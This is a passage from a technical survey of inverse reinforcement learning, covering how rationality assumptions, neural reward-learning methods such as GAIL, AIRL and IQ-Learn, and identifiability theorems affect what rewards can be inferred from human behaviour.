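A researcher cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards using choices alone, but can estimate β where the reward is known, for example by telling people what counts as a good result and recording how often they choose it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek, Brown and Dragan (2023) kept the softmax but fitted a separate β to each kind of feedback, because a person may be good at comparing two movements and clumsy at demonstrating one. The fitted values gave more accurate reward estimates than a default β, both in simulations and with real people.

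They found that overestimating β was especially harmful. For example, a person who prefers A to B by one unit and has a true β of 1 picks B by mistake 27% of the time. Suppose an observer who initially considers both preferences equally likely sees one such mistake. The observer becomes 62% confident that the person prefers B if they assume that β is 0.5, and 99.3% confident if they assume that it is 5. Underestimating β makes the observer learn slowly, but overestimating it lets one mistake outweigh a lot of correct evidence.

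Even one person's β may vary with the question. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β while keeping the softmax. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains language models on people's choices between answers. In this method, a language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. The comparison then gets

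β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β drops to a half and k sets how steeply it falls.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions written to provoke cognitive biases. They simulated human choices that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Training on these choices with the adjusted β raised a small language model's accuracy from 42.4% to 67.6%. Training with a fixed β lowered it to about 2%, whichever value they used. We would expect this from the scale problem, because changing a fixed β only rescales the rewards, and most of the choices still favour the wrong answer.

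The method depends heavily on how well the judge recognises bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, results improved by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, they improved by at most one point. Lowering β towards zero makes a comparison uninformative but doesn't turn a biased choice into evidence for the other answer, so the training needs some unbiased choices. Because the choices were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how well a judge would detect bias in real people's choices.

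### Differences that people fail to notice

A near-even split between two answers could mean that they are almost equally good. It could also mean that one is much better but few people noticed why, for example because it avoids a subtle error. The ordinary softmax treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, amends it by giving each question its own β and a default tendency η:

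log-odds of choosing the first option = η + β × (difference in reward).

β measures how much attention the person gives the question, and η covers influences such as the order or format of the answers. The rewards are the ones they would assign after careful thought. The formula resembles Matejka and McKay's model of rational inattention, but Xing treats it as a simplified description of behaviour.

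Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people get every comparison right. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no default tendencies. The table shows one version.

| Comparison | Difference in reward | Attention β | Log-odds | Choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
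| B against C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

Under the ordinary softmax, log-odds add up, as in Luce's argument. The first and third rows therefore imply log-odds of 0.6 for A against C, but the observed figure is 0.1. No set of rewards fits all three rows, so a program that fits the Bradley–Terry model can only approximate them. If each comparison is equally common, the fitted rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and zero for C, which ranks B first. More data would only increase the statistical confidence in this order.

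Low attention also makes each choice less informative. Suppose the true difference between two answers is one unit, and we want to know which is better with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's lower bound on the number of choices needed is 4 when β is 1 and 325 when β is 0.1. Those figures assume β is known. If both attention and default tendencies can vary freely between questions, any rewards can fit the observed choices.

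Xing used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models, to test whether log-odds add up across pairs of models as the ordinary softmax requires. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The part of the log-odds that no set of rewards can explain was 4.2% of the total (measured by weighted squares), compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The softmax is therefore not exactly right for these votes, but its error is small, at about 0.0013 bits of information lost per comparison after a correction for noise. Limited attention could cause this pattern, but so could pooling votes from many people and many kinds of question.

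### Mistakes that repeat

The ordinary softmax assumes that mistakes are independent. Suppose a commuter chooses every morning between two routes, and one is better by one unit of reward. With β = 1, the model predicts that the commuter will take the better route with 73% probability each morning. That prediction stays the same even after the commuter has taken the worse route ten mornings in a row, although an observer would expect the worse route again.

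Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) addressed this in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* by applying the exponential to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × expected return of π).

This method replaces the softmax over actions with a distribution over policies, in which good policies are still exponentially more likely than bad ones. A habit of always taking the worse route therefore starts with a low probability, but the observer raises it by Bayes' theorem each morning the person takes that route. In a cooperative cooking game, the method predicted people's play about as well as models trained to imitate people, while using far less human data.

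The change also affects what an observer can conclude about rewards. Ten trips on the same route are ten separate pieces of evidence that the commuter likes it if each morning's choice is independent, but only one if the commuter follows a fixed habit, because the first trip reveals the habit.

Some repeated mistakes come from false beliefs. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, keep the softmax over action values but compute those values from what the agent remembers. Their simulated agent starts in a hallway, can look at an object in a room below, and then has to walk to the matching object in one of two arms of a maze. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with probability θ. The agent plans with its own forgetfulness in mind:

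- With θ = 0, it looks once and goes straight to the right place.
- With θ = 0.4, it stays longer to collect several memories of the object.
- With θ = 0.7, it sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check.
- With θ = 1, it doesn't bother to look and picks an arm at random.

An observer who assumed the agent had perfect memory would have to attribute the trip back to noise or a liking for the lower room. Zhu, Katt and Kaski's program instead tracks many guesses about θ and what the agent remembers, and gives more weight to those that make the agent's actions likely. Its average error in θ fell by 90% within 45 steps. They also trained an assistant to use these estimates. It mostly did not intervene when agents had good memories, gave moderately forgetful agents both reminders and direct advice, and relied more on direct advice for the most forgetful.

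The conditions were favourable, because the program was given the reward, the layout of the maze and the way memories disappear, and the agents followed its model exactly. The experiment included no people, so it shows that behaviour can reveal a memory limit of a known kind, but not that human forgetting works this way.

### Demonstrators who teach

People who know that someone is learning from them may deliberately act less efficiently. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model such a teacher in three steps. Someone who is merely doing a task follows the Boltzmann-rational policy. An observer uses Bayes' theorem to infer the reward from that behaviour. The teacher anticipates the observer's inference and chooses a trajectory with probability

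P(τ | R) ∝ P(observer infers R from τ)^α,

where a larger α means a more deliberate teacher. This is still a softmax, but over the logarithm of the observer's belief in the true reward, which replaces the reward itself.

Suppose two paths lead to goal X, and a person heading there takes each half the time. A person heading for goal Y would take the first path 10% of the time and the second 40% of the time. If both goals are equally likely beforehand, an observer who sees the person start along the first path is 83% sure the goal is X, and one who sees the second is 56% sure. A teacher with α = 1 therefore takes the first path 60% of the time, and one with α = 5 takes it 88% of the time.

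In the first of two online experiments, Ho and colleagues told some people to reach a goal and others to show a partner where it was. For the two goals where one route was more revealing than another, those showing the goal took the more revealing route on an average of 1.8 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the others. In the second experiment, people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, where some colours were safe and others lost them points. Those doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it wandered across the safe colours and sometimes looped back. The people showing the task returned to earlier squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those doing it.

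A standard IRL program, which modelled everyone as just doing the task, recovered the tile rewards more accurately from people who were demonstrating the task than from people who were only doing it. A detour over a safe tile is evidence that the tile is harmless, whatever the person's reason for taking it. But the researchers had also constrained the program so that no coloured tile could have a positive reward. Without that limit, it might have wrongly inferred from a teacher's loops that the tiles had positive rewards.

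## Learning rewards with neural networks, 2016–2026

Rust's bus study and the Pittsburgh taxi study used rewards with a few parameters, in environments that a computer could solve exactly. Both conditions are rare in robotics. Designers had to invent the reward's features by hand, and it is hard to guess which ones will be useful. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) mentions a table-tennis project whose features included the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow. Its own method replaced hand-designed features with a neural network that takes in the robot's state and outputs a reward, but computing the partition function Z remained a problem.

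### Why fitting a reward requires a sampler

Ziebart and colleagues' two passes avoid listing every trajectory but still visit every state. A robot arm with seven joints has at least 14 state variables, a position and a speed for each joint, and allowing only ten values per variable already gives 10¹⁴ states. The passes also need the transition probabilities, which nobody knows for a task such as sliding a plate into a rack.

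Write R_θ(τ) for the return that a network with parameters θ assigns to a trajectory. The gradient of the demonstrations' average log-probability is

(average of ∇R_θ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇R_θ over the exp(R_θ) distribution).

This is the earlier "observed minus expected features", with the network's gradient in place of the features. The first term raises the reward of what the demonstrator did, and the second lowers the reward of whatever is likely under the current model. Without the second term, the network could give everything a high reward.

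A program can estimate the second average from samples instead of summing over all trajectories. But the samples have to come from the current exp(R_θ) distribution, which changes whenever θ does. Drawing them requires a policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy, and finding one is a reinforcement learning problem. The program therefore learns the reward and the policy together. This produces a policy that imitates the demonstrator and perhaps also a reward that would work in other environments.

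### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel estimate Z by *importance sampling*. They draw trajectories from some other distribution q and correct for the difference:

Z = average over samples from q of exp(R(τ)) / q(τ).

For the three actions with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, Z is 11.107. If q picks them equally often, each sample contributes 22.2, 8.2 or 3, which average to 11.107. If q picks A only 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between B and C, the average is still correct in the long run. But ten samples have a 90% chance of missing A, and the estimate is then typically about 3.8, a third of the true value. If q is the exp(R) distribution itself, every sample contributes exactly 11.107, so one sample is enough.

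The best sampler is therefore the distribution that the program is trying to learn. Guided cost learning (a "cost" is a reward with its sign reversed) approaches it in alternating steps:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and record the trajectories.
2. Update the reward network, using all the trajectories recorded so far to estimate Z.
3. Improve the policy for the new reward plus entropy, limiting how far it can move in one step.

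With small batches, the researchers also had to add demonstrations to the samples used to estimate Z. Otherwise the network could keep raising the reward of the demonstrations while the estimate, based on very different trajectories, hardly changed. They also penalised rewards that changed abruptly over time and, for tasks with a goal, rewards that failed to rise steadily along a demonstration. Like Ng and Russell's preference for simple rewards, these penalties reflect assumptions about what rewards look like.

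To test the method, the researchers guided a PR2 robot's arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each of two tasks. In the first, the robot had to place a plate in a dish rack. With a hand-written cost function, it had moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. Guided cost learning succeeded every time, as did new policies trained on the learned reward for other rack positions. An earlier method that did not adapt its sampler never succeeded.

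In the second task, the robot used a camera to find a cup and poured almonds into it. When the robot practised with the cup in a new position while the program was still updating the reward, its policy succeeded 84.7% of the time. When the researchers froze the reward and trained a new policy on it, the success rate fell to 34%. The reward explained the demonstrations only locally, so it was a poor guide in unfamiliar situations. Finn and colleagues point out that one can still learn from demonstrations by keeping the policy and discarding the reward.

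### The link with generative adversarial networks

Guided cost learning resembles the generative adversarial network (GAN), a method other researchers had developed to generate images. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability D that a given sample is real. If real data have distribution p and the generator's samples have distribution q, the best possible discriminator is D = p/(p + q).

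Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, apply this to trajectories. The generator is now a policy, so the program can compute q, and only p is unknown. They model p with the exp(R) distribution:

D(τ) = (exp(R(τ))/Z) / (exp(R(τ))/Z + q(τ)).

They prove that training this discriminator performs the same fit as guided cost learning. The Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is the importance-sampling estimate, and at that Z the gradient for the reward is the one above. A generator loss of log(1 − D) − log D simplifies to log q(τ) + log Z − R(τ), so minimising its expected value maximises expected reward plus entropy, which is also the sampler's objective in guided cost learning.

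The special form of D preserves the reward. Suppose the policy has learned to pick A, B and C with the demonstrator's probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. The policy's actions are then indistinguishable from the demonstrator's, so D is one half for every action. This requires R − log Z to equal log q, which is −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 for the three actions, so the reward network still has the correct differences of one unit. An ordinary discriminator, which outputs D directly, would give one half for every action, and the reward could not be recovered from it.

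Behaviour cloning maximises the policy's likelihood directly, but training a second network to learn the reward can help when the policy cannot represent all of the demonstrator's behaviour. Suppose a demonstrator passes a tree on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and the policy can represent only a single path with some spread around it. Cloning fits that path to both routes at once, so it runs between them, into the tree. A policy trained against a learned reward tends to settle on one of the good paths. The reward network still has to represent both, but it is usually easier to design a network that scores paths than one that generates them.

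### GAIL: imitation without a reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, ask what policy results from running IRL and then training on the recovered reward. They describe each policy by its *occupancy measure*, which is how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Different policies have different occupancy measures. They prove that if the rewards are unrestricted, the final policy has the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator. The reward serves as a set of Lagrange multipliers, as in the maximum-entropy derivation, but with one for each state-action pair instead of one for each feature.

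Someone who only wants the policy can therefore match occupancy measures directly. With limited data, matching them exactly would be a mistake, because the policy could never do anything missing from the recordings. Restricting the reward to a few features, as Abbeel and Ng did, avoids this but works only if the features are well chosen. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, uses a discriminator to measure how far apart the two occupancy measures are. The discriminator is trained to tell the policy's individual state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, while the policy learns to produce pairs that resemble the demonstrator's.

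Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid figure walk, GAIL matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, whereas behaviour cloning never got above 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with a simple arm. GAIL removed the need to write a reward, but it needed about as much practice in the simulator as it had taken to train the demonstrator on the true reward.

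When GAIL succeeds, its discriminator outputs one half everywhere. A reward computed from that output is the same for every action, so it cannot train a new policy.

### AIRL: separating the reward from shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to recover a reward that still works when the environment changes. They first tried the GAN version of guided cost learning, but judging whole trajectories made its estimates so noisy that it failed on all but the simplest of four imitation tasks. Their method, AIRL, judges single steps instead:

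D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)).

When the policy matches the demonstrator, D is one half and f equals log π(a|s). This is the "trivial estimator" that Rawat and Rust warn about. By the soft Bellman equations, in a deterministic environment,

log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s).

The last two terms are a form of *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward for some function Φ of the state. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because the added terms cancel along a trajectory, except for a term that depends only on the starting state. It can also speed up learning by rewarding progress immediately.

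Using log π(a|s) as the reward causes problems when the environment changes. Suppose a demonstrator can open either of two doors, and opening a door earns no reward in itself. The room behind the left door is worth 9 because it leads to a goal, and the room behind the right door is worth 2. Without discounting, log π(a|s) is 7 higher for opening the left door. If someone then swaps the rooms, a learner trained on this reward still gets 7 more for opening the left door, although that choice is now worse by 7.

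AIRL therefore splits f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network h is meant to absorb the shaping, and g is the reward to keep. Because g depends only on the state, it cannot reward the learner for opening a particular door. Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant, and h recovers the value function, if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state and the states are sufficiently connected. They also prove that a reward can lead to the right policy under every possible change of dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. The recovery guarantee therefore does not cover a demonstrator who also cares about the effort of each action.

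In random environments with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward and led to the best policy after the researchers changed the transitions. Another version, whose reward could also depend on the action, learned a shaped reward and did only slightly better than acting at random after the change.

The disabled ant was a harder test. The researchers trained a new policy on each recovered reward. GAIL has no reward to reuse, so they transferred its learned policy instead.

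| What the researchers transferred | Score of the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| GAIL's policy | −58.8 |
| State-only reward from the GAN version of guided cost learning | −43.4 |
| AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| The true reward, for comparison | 315.5 |

Only AIRL's state-only reward got the ant moving forwards, and even then it scored only 41% of what it achieved with the true reward.

Restricting the reward to states also lowers performance when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions, slightly above the demonstrator, and 892 with a state-only reward. GAIL scored 1,643. A researcher who only needs an imitator in the original environment therefore has little reason to use a state-only reward.

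### IQ-Learn: one function instead of two

Adversarial training is often unstable, because each network's target moves whenever the other one learns. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid this for discrete actions by learning a single soft Q-function. A softmax over Q gives the policy, a log-sum-exp gives V, and rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

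Suppose Q is 12 for action A and 11 for action B, γ is 0.9, and the actions lead to states with soft values of 10 and 12. The policy picks A 73% of the time. Subtracting each next state's discounted value from Q gives rewards of 12 − 9 = 3 for A and 11 − 10.8 = 0.2 for B. Every Q corresponds to exactly one reward, so a search over Q-functions covers all the rewards that a search over reward networks could find. With finitely many states and actions, the objective also has a single peak.

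When the program has only recorded data, one version of the method maximises

(average of log π(a|s) over the demonstrations) − (1/4α) × (average of r(s, a)² over the demonstrations),

where a larger α allows larger rewards. The first term is the likelihood that behaviour cloning maximises. Adding any function of the state to Q leaves it unchanged, because the policy stays the same, but this does change the reward. The penalty in the second term therefore decides which of these rewards the method returns.

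IQ-Learn was a large improvement at imitation. Given one demonstration of a walking humanoid, it scored 5,227, close to the demonstrator's 5,313. GAIL, which had matched its demonstrator on a humanoid in Ho and Ermon's tests, scored 233. On a task with a one-legged hopping robot, IQ-Learn's rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards.

That correlation was measured in the environment where the program learned the rewards, so it does not show that they would work elsewhere. A shaped reward can look accurate there and still mislead a learner once the dynamics change. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics, which prevents simple transfer. For future work, they suggest training a separate reward model from the finished Q-function.

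### Routes in Google Maps

The largest published application of IRL, like the Pittsburgh taxi study, inferred route preferences from recorded trips. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a reward with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips on a worldwide road network with about 200 million states. Because the researchers had a map of the network, they could plan routes directly and did not need to train a policy as a sampler. They divided the world into regions, fitted a separate reward to each, and merged road segments that offered no choice of turn. Training the final model took 1.4 GPU-years.

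They also reduced the computation needed for planning. Their method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), assumes that a driver makes softmax choices for the first H steps and then follows the best remaining route, which a standard shortest-path algorithm can find quickly. Different values of H give three of the older models. The table shows how often each method's best route exactly matched the driver's route in nine test areas, using the largest reward model.

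| Softmax steps (H) | Behavioural model | Driving | Mopeds and scooters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maximum margin planning | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| 1 | Boltzmann-rational policy | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Finite horizon (10 worked best) | RHIP | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Unlimited | exp(R) over routes | 50.1% | 54.9% |

With H = 10, training was also 70% faster than with the exp(R) model. The researchers suggest that drivers may consider all the routes within some distance and only approximate the rest, but the differences between the last three rows are too small to be strong evidence about human psychology. As in Pittsburgh, improving the reward mattered more. RHIP matched 45.5% of driving routes with a simple linear reward, and 50.3% when the researchers added a neural network and a separate parameter for every road segment.

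Some of those parameters correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which is never closed. The model learned to offset the resulting penalty because people kept driving through.

Worldwide, the share of exactly matched driving routes rose from 42.8% with Google's hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The often-quoted upper figure of 24% applies only to mopeds and scooters in the test areas. Both figures measure agreement with the routes people took, which may not be the routes they would have preferred. The people whose trips were recorded were using navigation at the time, so their choices may partly reflect the directions they received.

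The reward in this system has to work in new situations because users request new combinations of start and destination. Google can compute the reward of each turn once, store it, and search for the best route on request. A policy would need separate probabilities for every destination and would have to run at every step of every route. But the reward transfers only to new routes on familiar roads. The regional rewards were less accurate outside their own regions, and a parameter that describes one gate in Nottingham doesn't help elsewhere.

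### More stable fits and confidence intervals

Recent work has tried to make reward fitting more reliable. Reinforcement learning became more stable when researchers limited how far each update could move a policy. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, 2025) applies the same idea to rewards, aiming for updates that steadily raise the likelihood of the demonstrations. Raising this likelihood is equivalent to narrowing the gap in return between the demonstrator and the policy that the current reward produces. When several rewards make the demonstrations equally likely, steadier fitting does not determine which one the method will find.

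A second approach avoids both adversarial training and repeated planning. If the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy policy with β = 1, then

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The first step is to estimate π by training a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. To find V, the analyst has to assume the reward of one action in every state. In the bus study, this could be the known cost of replacing an engine, converted to the units of the model. For that action a₀, the equation becomes

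V(s) = r(s, a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s′)], with s′ the state that follows a₀.

A program can start from a guess for V, fit a regression that predicts V(s′) from s, update V with the result, and repeat. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ if the regressions are accurate. Once V has converged, the first equation gives the reward of every other action.

In 2025, van der Laan and colleagues reduced IRL to classification and regression in this way. They have also derived confidence intervals that remain valid when the estimates come from flexible machine-learning methods. Rawat and Rust also see promise in combining two-step methods from econometrics with model-free reinforcement learning.

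The intervals measure only the uncertainty from limited data. The demonstrations cannot confirm the assumed reward for a₀, because a different assumption would give a different V and a different reward but the same policy. If the assumption is wrong, more data will narrow the interval around the wrong reward.

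## Which rewards behaviour cannot tell apart, 2010–2026

The confidence intervals of van der Laan and colleagues depend on an assumed reward for one action in every state. Any method needs some assumption of this kind, because even if the demonstrator follows the behavioural model exactly and the observer can watch forever, many different rewards produce the same policy.

Ng and Russell had described all the rewards that fit an optimal policy. Dvijotham and Todorov studied a special class of environments in 2010. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) described all the rewards that fit a maximum causal entropy policy.

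### One free number per state

Unlimited data tell the observer the policy and the transition probabilities, but not the soft value V. Cao and colleagues prove that V could be anything. With β = 1, choose any function v of the state and define

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

To check that this reward produces the observed policy, suppose that the soft value of every state is v. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] = log π(a|s) + v(s).

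The log-sum-exp of Q over the actions is v(s) + log Σ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to one. So v satisfies the soft Bellman equations, which have only one solution when γ is below 1. The resulting policy is exp(Q − v), which is π. Every choice of v therefore gives a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly, and no other reward does. (For other values of β, divide log π by β.)

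Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the k probabilities in each state must add up to one. An analyst supplies the missing number for each state by assuming the reward of one action there.

The *feasible reward set* is the set of all rewards that fit the behaviour. Any two rewards in this set differ by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the term that AIRL's second network is meant to absorb. Here Φ is the difference between the two rewards' v functions.

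Cao and colleagues consider rewards that depend only on the state and action. Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the next state, which adds a second ambiguity that they call *S′-redistribution*. It changes the rewards of an action's possible outcomes without changing their average. A driver whose highway trip scores −10 on a clear evening and −30 on the one evening in five with a jam behaves the same as a driver whose trip always scores −14. It can also assign any reward to an outcome that never happens.

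They prove that a maximum causal entropy policy and a Boltzmann-rational policy each determine the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Neither ambiguity matters while the environment stays the same, because two rewards that differ only in these ways rank all policies in the same order. An observer who picks the wrong one still knows which of any two policies the demonstrator would prefer.

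### Why mistakes are informative

An optimal policy reveals much less. If a demonstrator always picks A from A, B and C, the rewards could be 2, 1 and 0, or 2, −100 and 1.9, so the observer cannot tell whether B or C is better. Skalse and Abate prove that an optimal policy is never enough to determine the ranking of all policies, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. An optimal policy may not even reveal all the best actions, because a demonstrator with two equally good options might always take the same one.

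A noisy demonstrator also picks B and C sometimes, and the observer can use the log-odds to work out how much worse they are. So mistakes help the observer if they follow the assumed rule and are common enough to count. If an action is one unit worse and β is 10, the demonstrator picks it about once in 22,000 choices. The theorems still hold for any finite β because they assume unlimited data.

### When harmless ambiguity does damage

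This ambiguity becomes a problem when someone uses the recovered reward in a different environment. Suppose an environment has two states, x and y, and two actions, stay and move. Moving gives a reward of −1, staying gives 0, and γ is 0.9. With β = 1, the demonstrator stays 73% of the time in either state. Suppose we then add shaping with a potential of 0 at x and 10 at y.

| Step | True reward | Added by shaping | Recovered reward |
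|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from x to y | −1 | +9 | 8 |
| Stay in y | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Move from y to x | −1 | −10 | −11 |

An agent that moves to y and straight back gains 9, then loses 10 one step later, which is worth 9 at the start after discounting. If it remains in y, it loses 1 at every later step, and those discounted losses also total 9. The shaping cancels out either way, so the demonstrator would still stay 73% of the time.

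Then the environment changes, so that the move from x fails half the time, leaving the agent in x. The harmless amount to add is now 0.9 × (0.5 × 10) = 4.5. But the recovered reward still adds 9 for every attempt, whether or not it succeeds, so it overvalues moving from x by 4.5. A learner that maximises this reward tries to reach y, goes back to x as soon as it arrives, and tries again. Starting from x, this plan is worth 21 under the recovered reward but −10 under the true reward, because the true reward is −1 at every step. Staying in x would have a true value of 0.

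Shaping would have been safe if the observer had stored it separately for each outcome, with 9 for a successful move and 0 for a failed one. The average would then have fallen to 4.5 automatically. The harm comes from giving a failed move the same 9, which is a case of S′-redistribution. Moves never failed in the old environment, so no amount of behaviour there could have revealed the error.

Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee holds once the transition probabilities change, even in a single state. However small the change, some pairs of rewards that fit the old behaviour rank policies in the new environment in almost opposite orders. A small change can have this effect because the potential can be arbitrarily large. If the move fails once in a hundred attempts, a potential of 10 at y causes an error of 0.09 per attempt, and a potential of 1,000 causes an error of 9. The theorem describes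 the worst reward that fits, which a given program would not necessarily return.

The guarantee also fails if the discount factor changes, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. With γ = 0.5, moving to y and staying there is worth 8 − 1 = 7 under the recovered reward, because the learner discounts the later losses heavily. It would leave x, although staying there is still better under the true reward.

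All these results assume exponential discounting, where each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor. People seem to discount hyperbolically, for example with a weight of 1/(1 + t) after t steps. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example in which buying a gym membership, exercising and enjoying the benefit have rewards of −1, −16 and 30 on successive steps. Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After the agent buys the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it goes home instead. For agents that discount this way, behaviour does not in general determine the reward precisely enough to identify the optimal policy.

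### Evidence that narrows the set

A second environment may determine a reward that one environment leaves ambiguous. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount factors. Each agent's policy gives a formula for the reward with its own unknown v, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action. With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations in 2n unknowns. The equations determine the reward up to a constant if the two situations differ enough, a condition that Cao and colleagues define precisely and call *value-distinguishing*.

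The two-state example meets this condition. When the move from x starts to fail half the time, a demonstrator with the true reward still stays in x 73% of the time, while one with the recovered reward would try to move 89% of the time. Watching the demonstrator in the new environment therefore rules out the shaped reward, as would watching a second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor.

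The observer has to know β and both discount factors, and the reward has to be the same in both cases. The environments also need to differ substantially. If they are nearly alike, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the recovered reward.

A deadline can help distinguish between rewards, as a second environment can. Kim, Garg, Shiragur and Ermon studied this in 2021 for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended their result to random ones. With one step left, the future no longer matters, so the log-odds between two actions give the difference in their immediate rewards. One step earlier, the log-odds also depend on which state the agent will end up in, which reveals how the states compare. Shaping would be visible in the last step, when a demonstrator in x with the recovered reward would almost always move,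 because it would collect 8 and the deadline would come before the offsetting loss.

This requires a reward that does not change as the deadline approaches, a known reward for the final state, and separate data on behaviour at each number of remaining steps. It also requires a suitable environment. A deterministic environment is suitable if the agent can reach every state from the start, the deadline is far enough away, and the agent can either stay put at the start or return to it by two loops whose lengths share no common factor. The method fails, for example, if a worker has to alternate between home and office at every step. Adding 9 to every reward at the office and subtracting 10 from every reward at home then changes the total reward by an amount the worker cannot influence, so the worker's behaviour stays the same.

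Several demonstrators in one environment can also narrow the set of possible rewards, even if all of them are poor. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the observer knows an upper bound ε on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible, rather than modelling the demonstrators' noise. If someone with ε = 0.1 always picks A in a single choice, no other action's reward can exceed A's by more than 0.1. The observer keeps only the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's bound, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

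Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that transport the agent elsewhere. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and ignored the rest. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best return under the recovered reward. This gap shrank from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. For a maximum-entropy method, it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method assigns high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given portal.

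A reward that is the same everywhere would score a perfect zero on this measure and satisfy every bound. Kim and colleagues avoid this by choosing, from the rewards that remain, the one that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy known to be worse. Some of the improvement may come from this extra knowledge about the baseline.

Their second experiment is harder to pass with an uninformative reward. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made dummy calls to the others. The researchers trained a small language model on these demonstrations, then checked how often it scored a fully correct answer above one with about one mistake. A constant reward would get 50%. The new method's accuracy rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five, while the maximum-entropy method averaged 32%.

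The main difficulty is choosing bounds tight enough to exclude many rewards without excluding the true one. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them, starting with loose bounds and tightening them gradually.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

An observer with no further evidence can still use a rule to pick one reward. The rule may be based on knowledge about the demonstrator or chosen only for convenience.

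Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that change over time, such as those of an animal that explores until it gets thirsty. The ambiguity then arises again at every time step. One of their two rules is to choose the rewards that change as rarely as possible. Their algorithm works backward from the last step, extending the current interval as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour, and then starts a new one.

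On a 5 × 5 grid with 50 time steps and five changes of reward, the program found all five changes when given either the exact policy or 8 million trajectories. It reported an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. The rule favours a simple history unless the data contradict it, so a low count may only reflect a lack of data.

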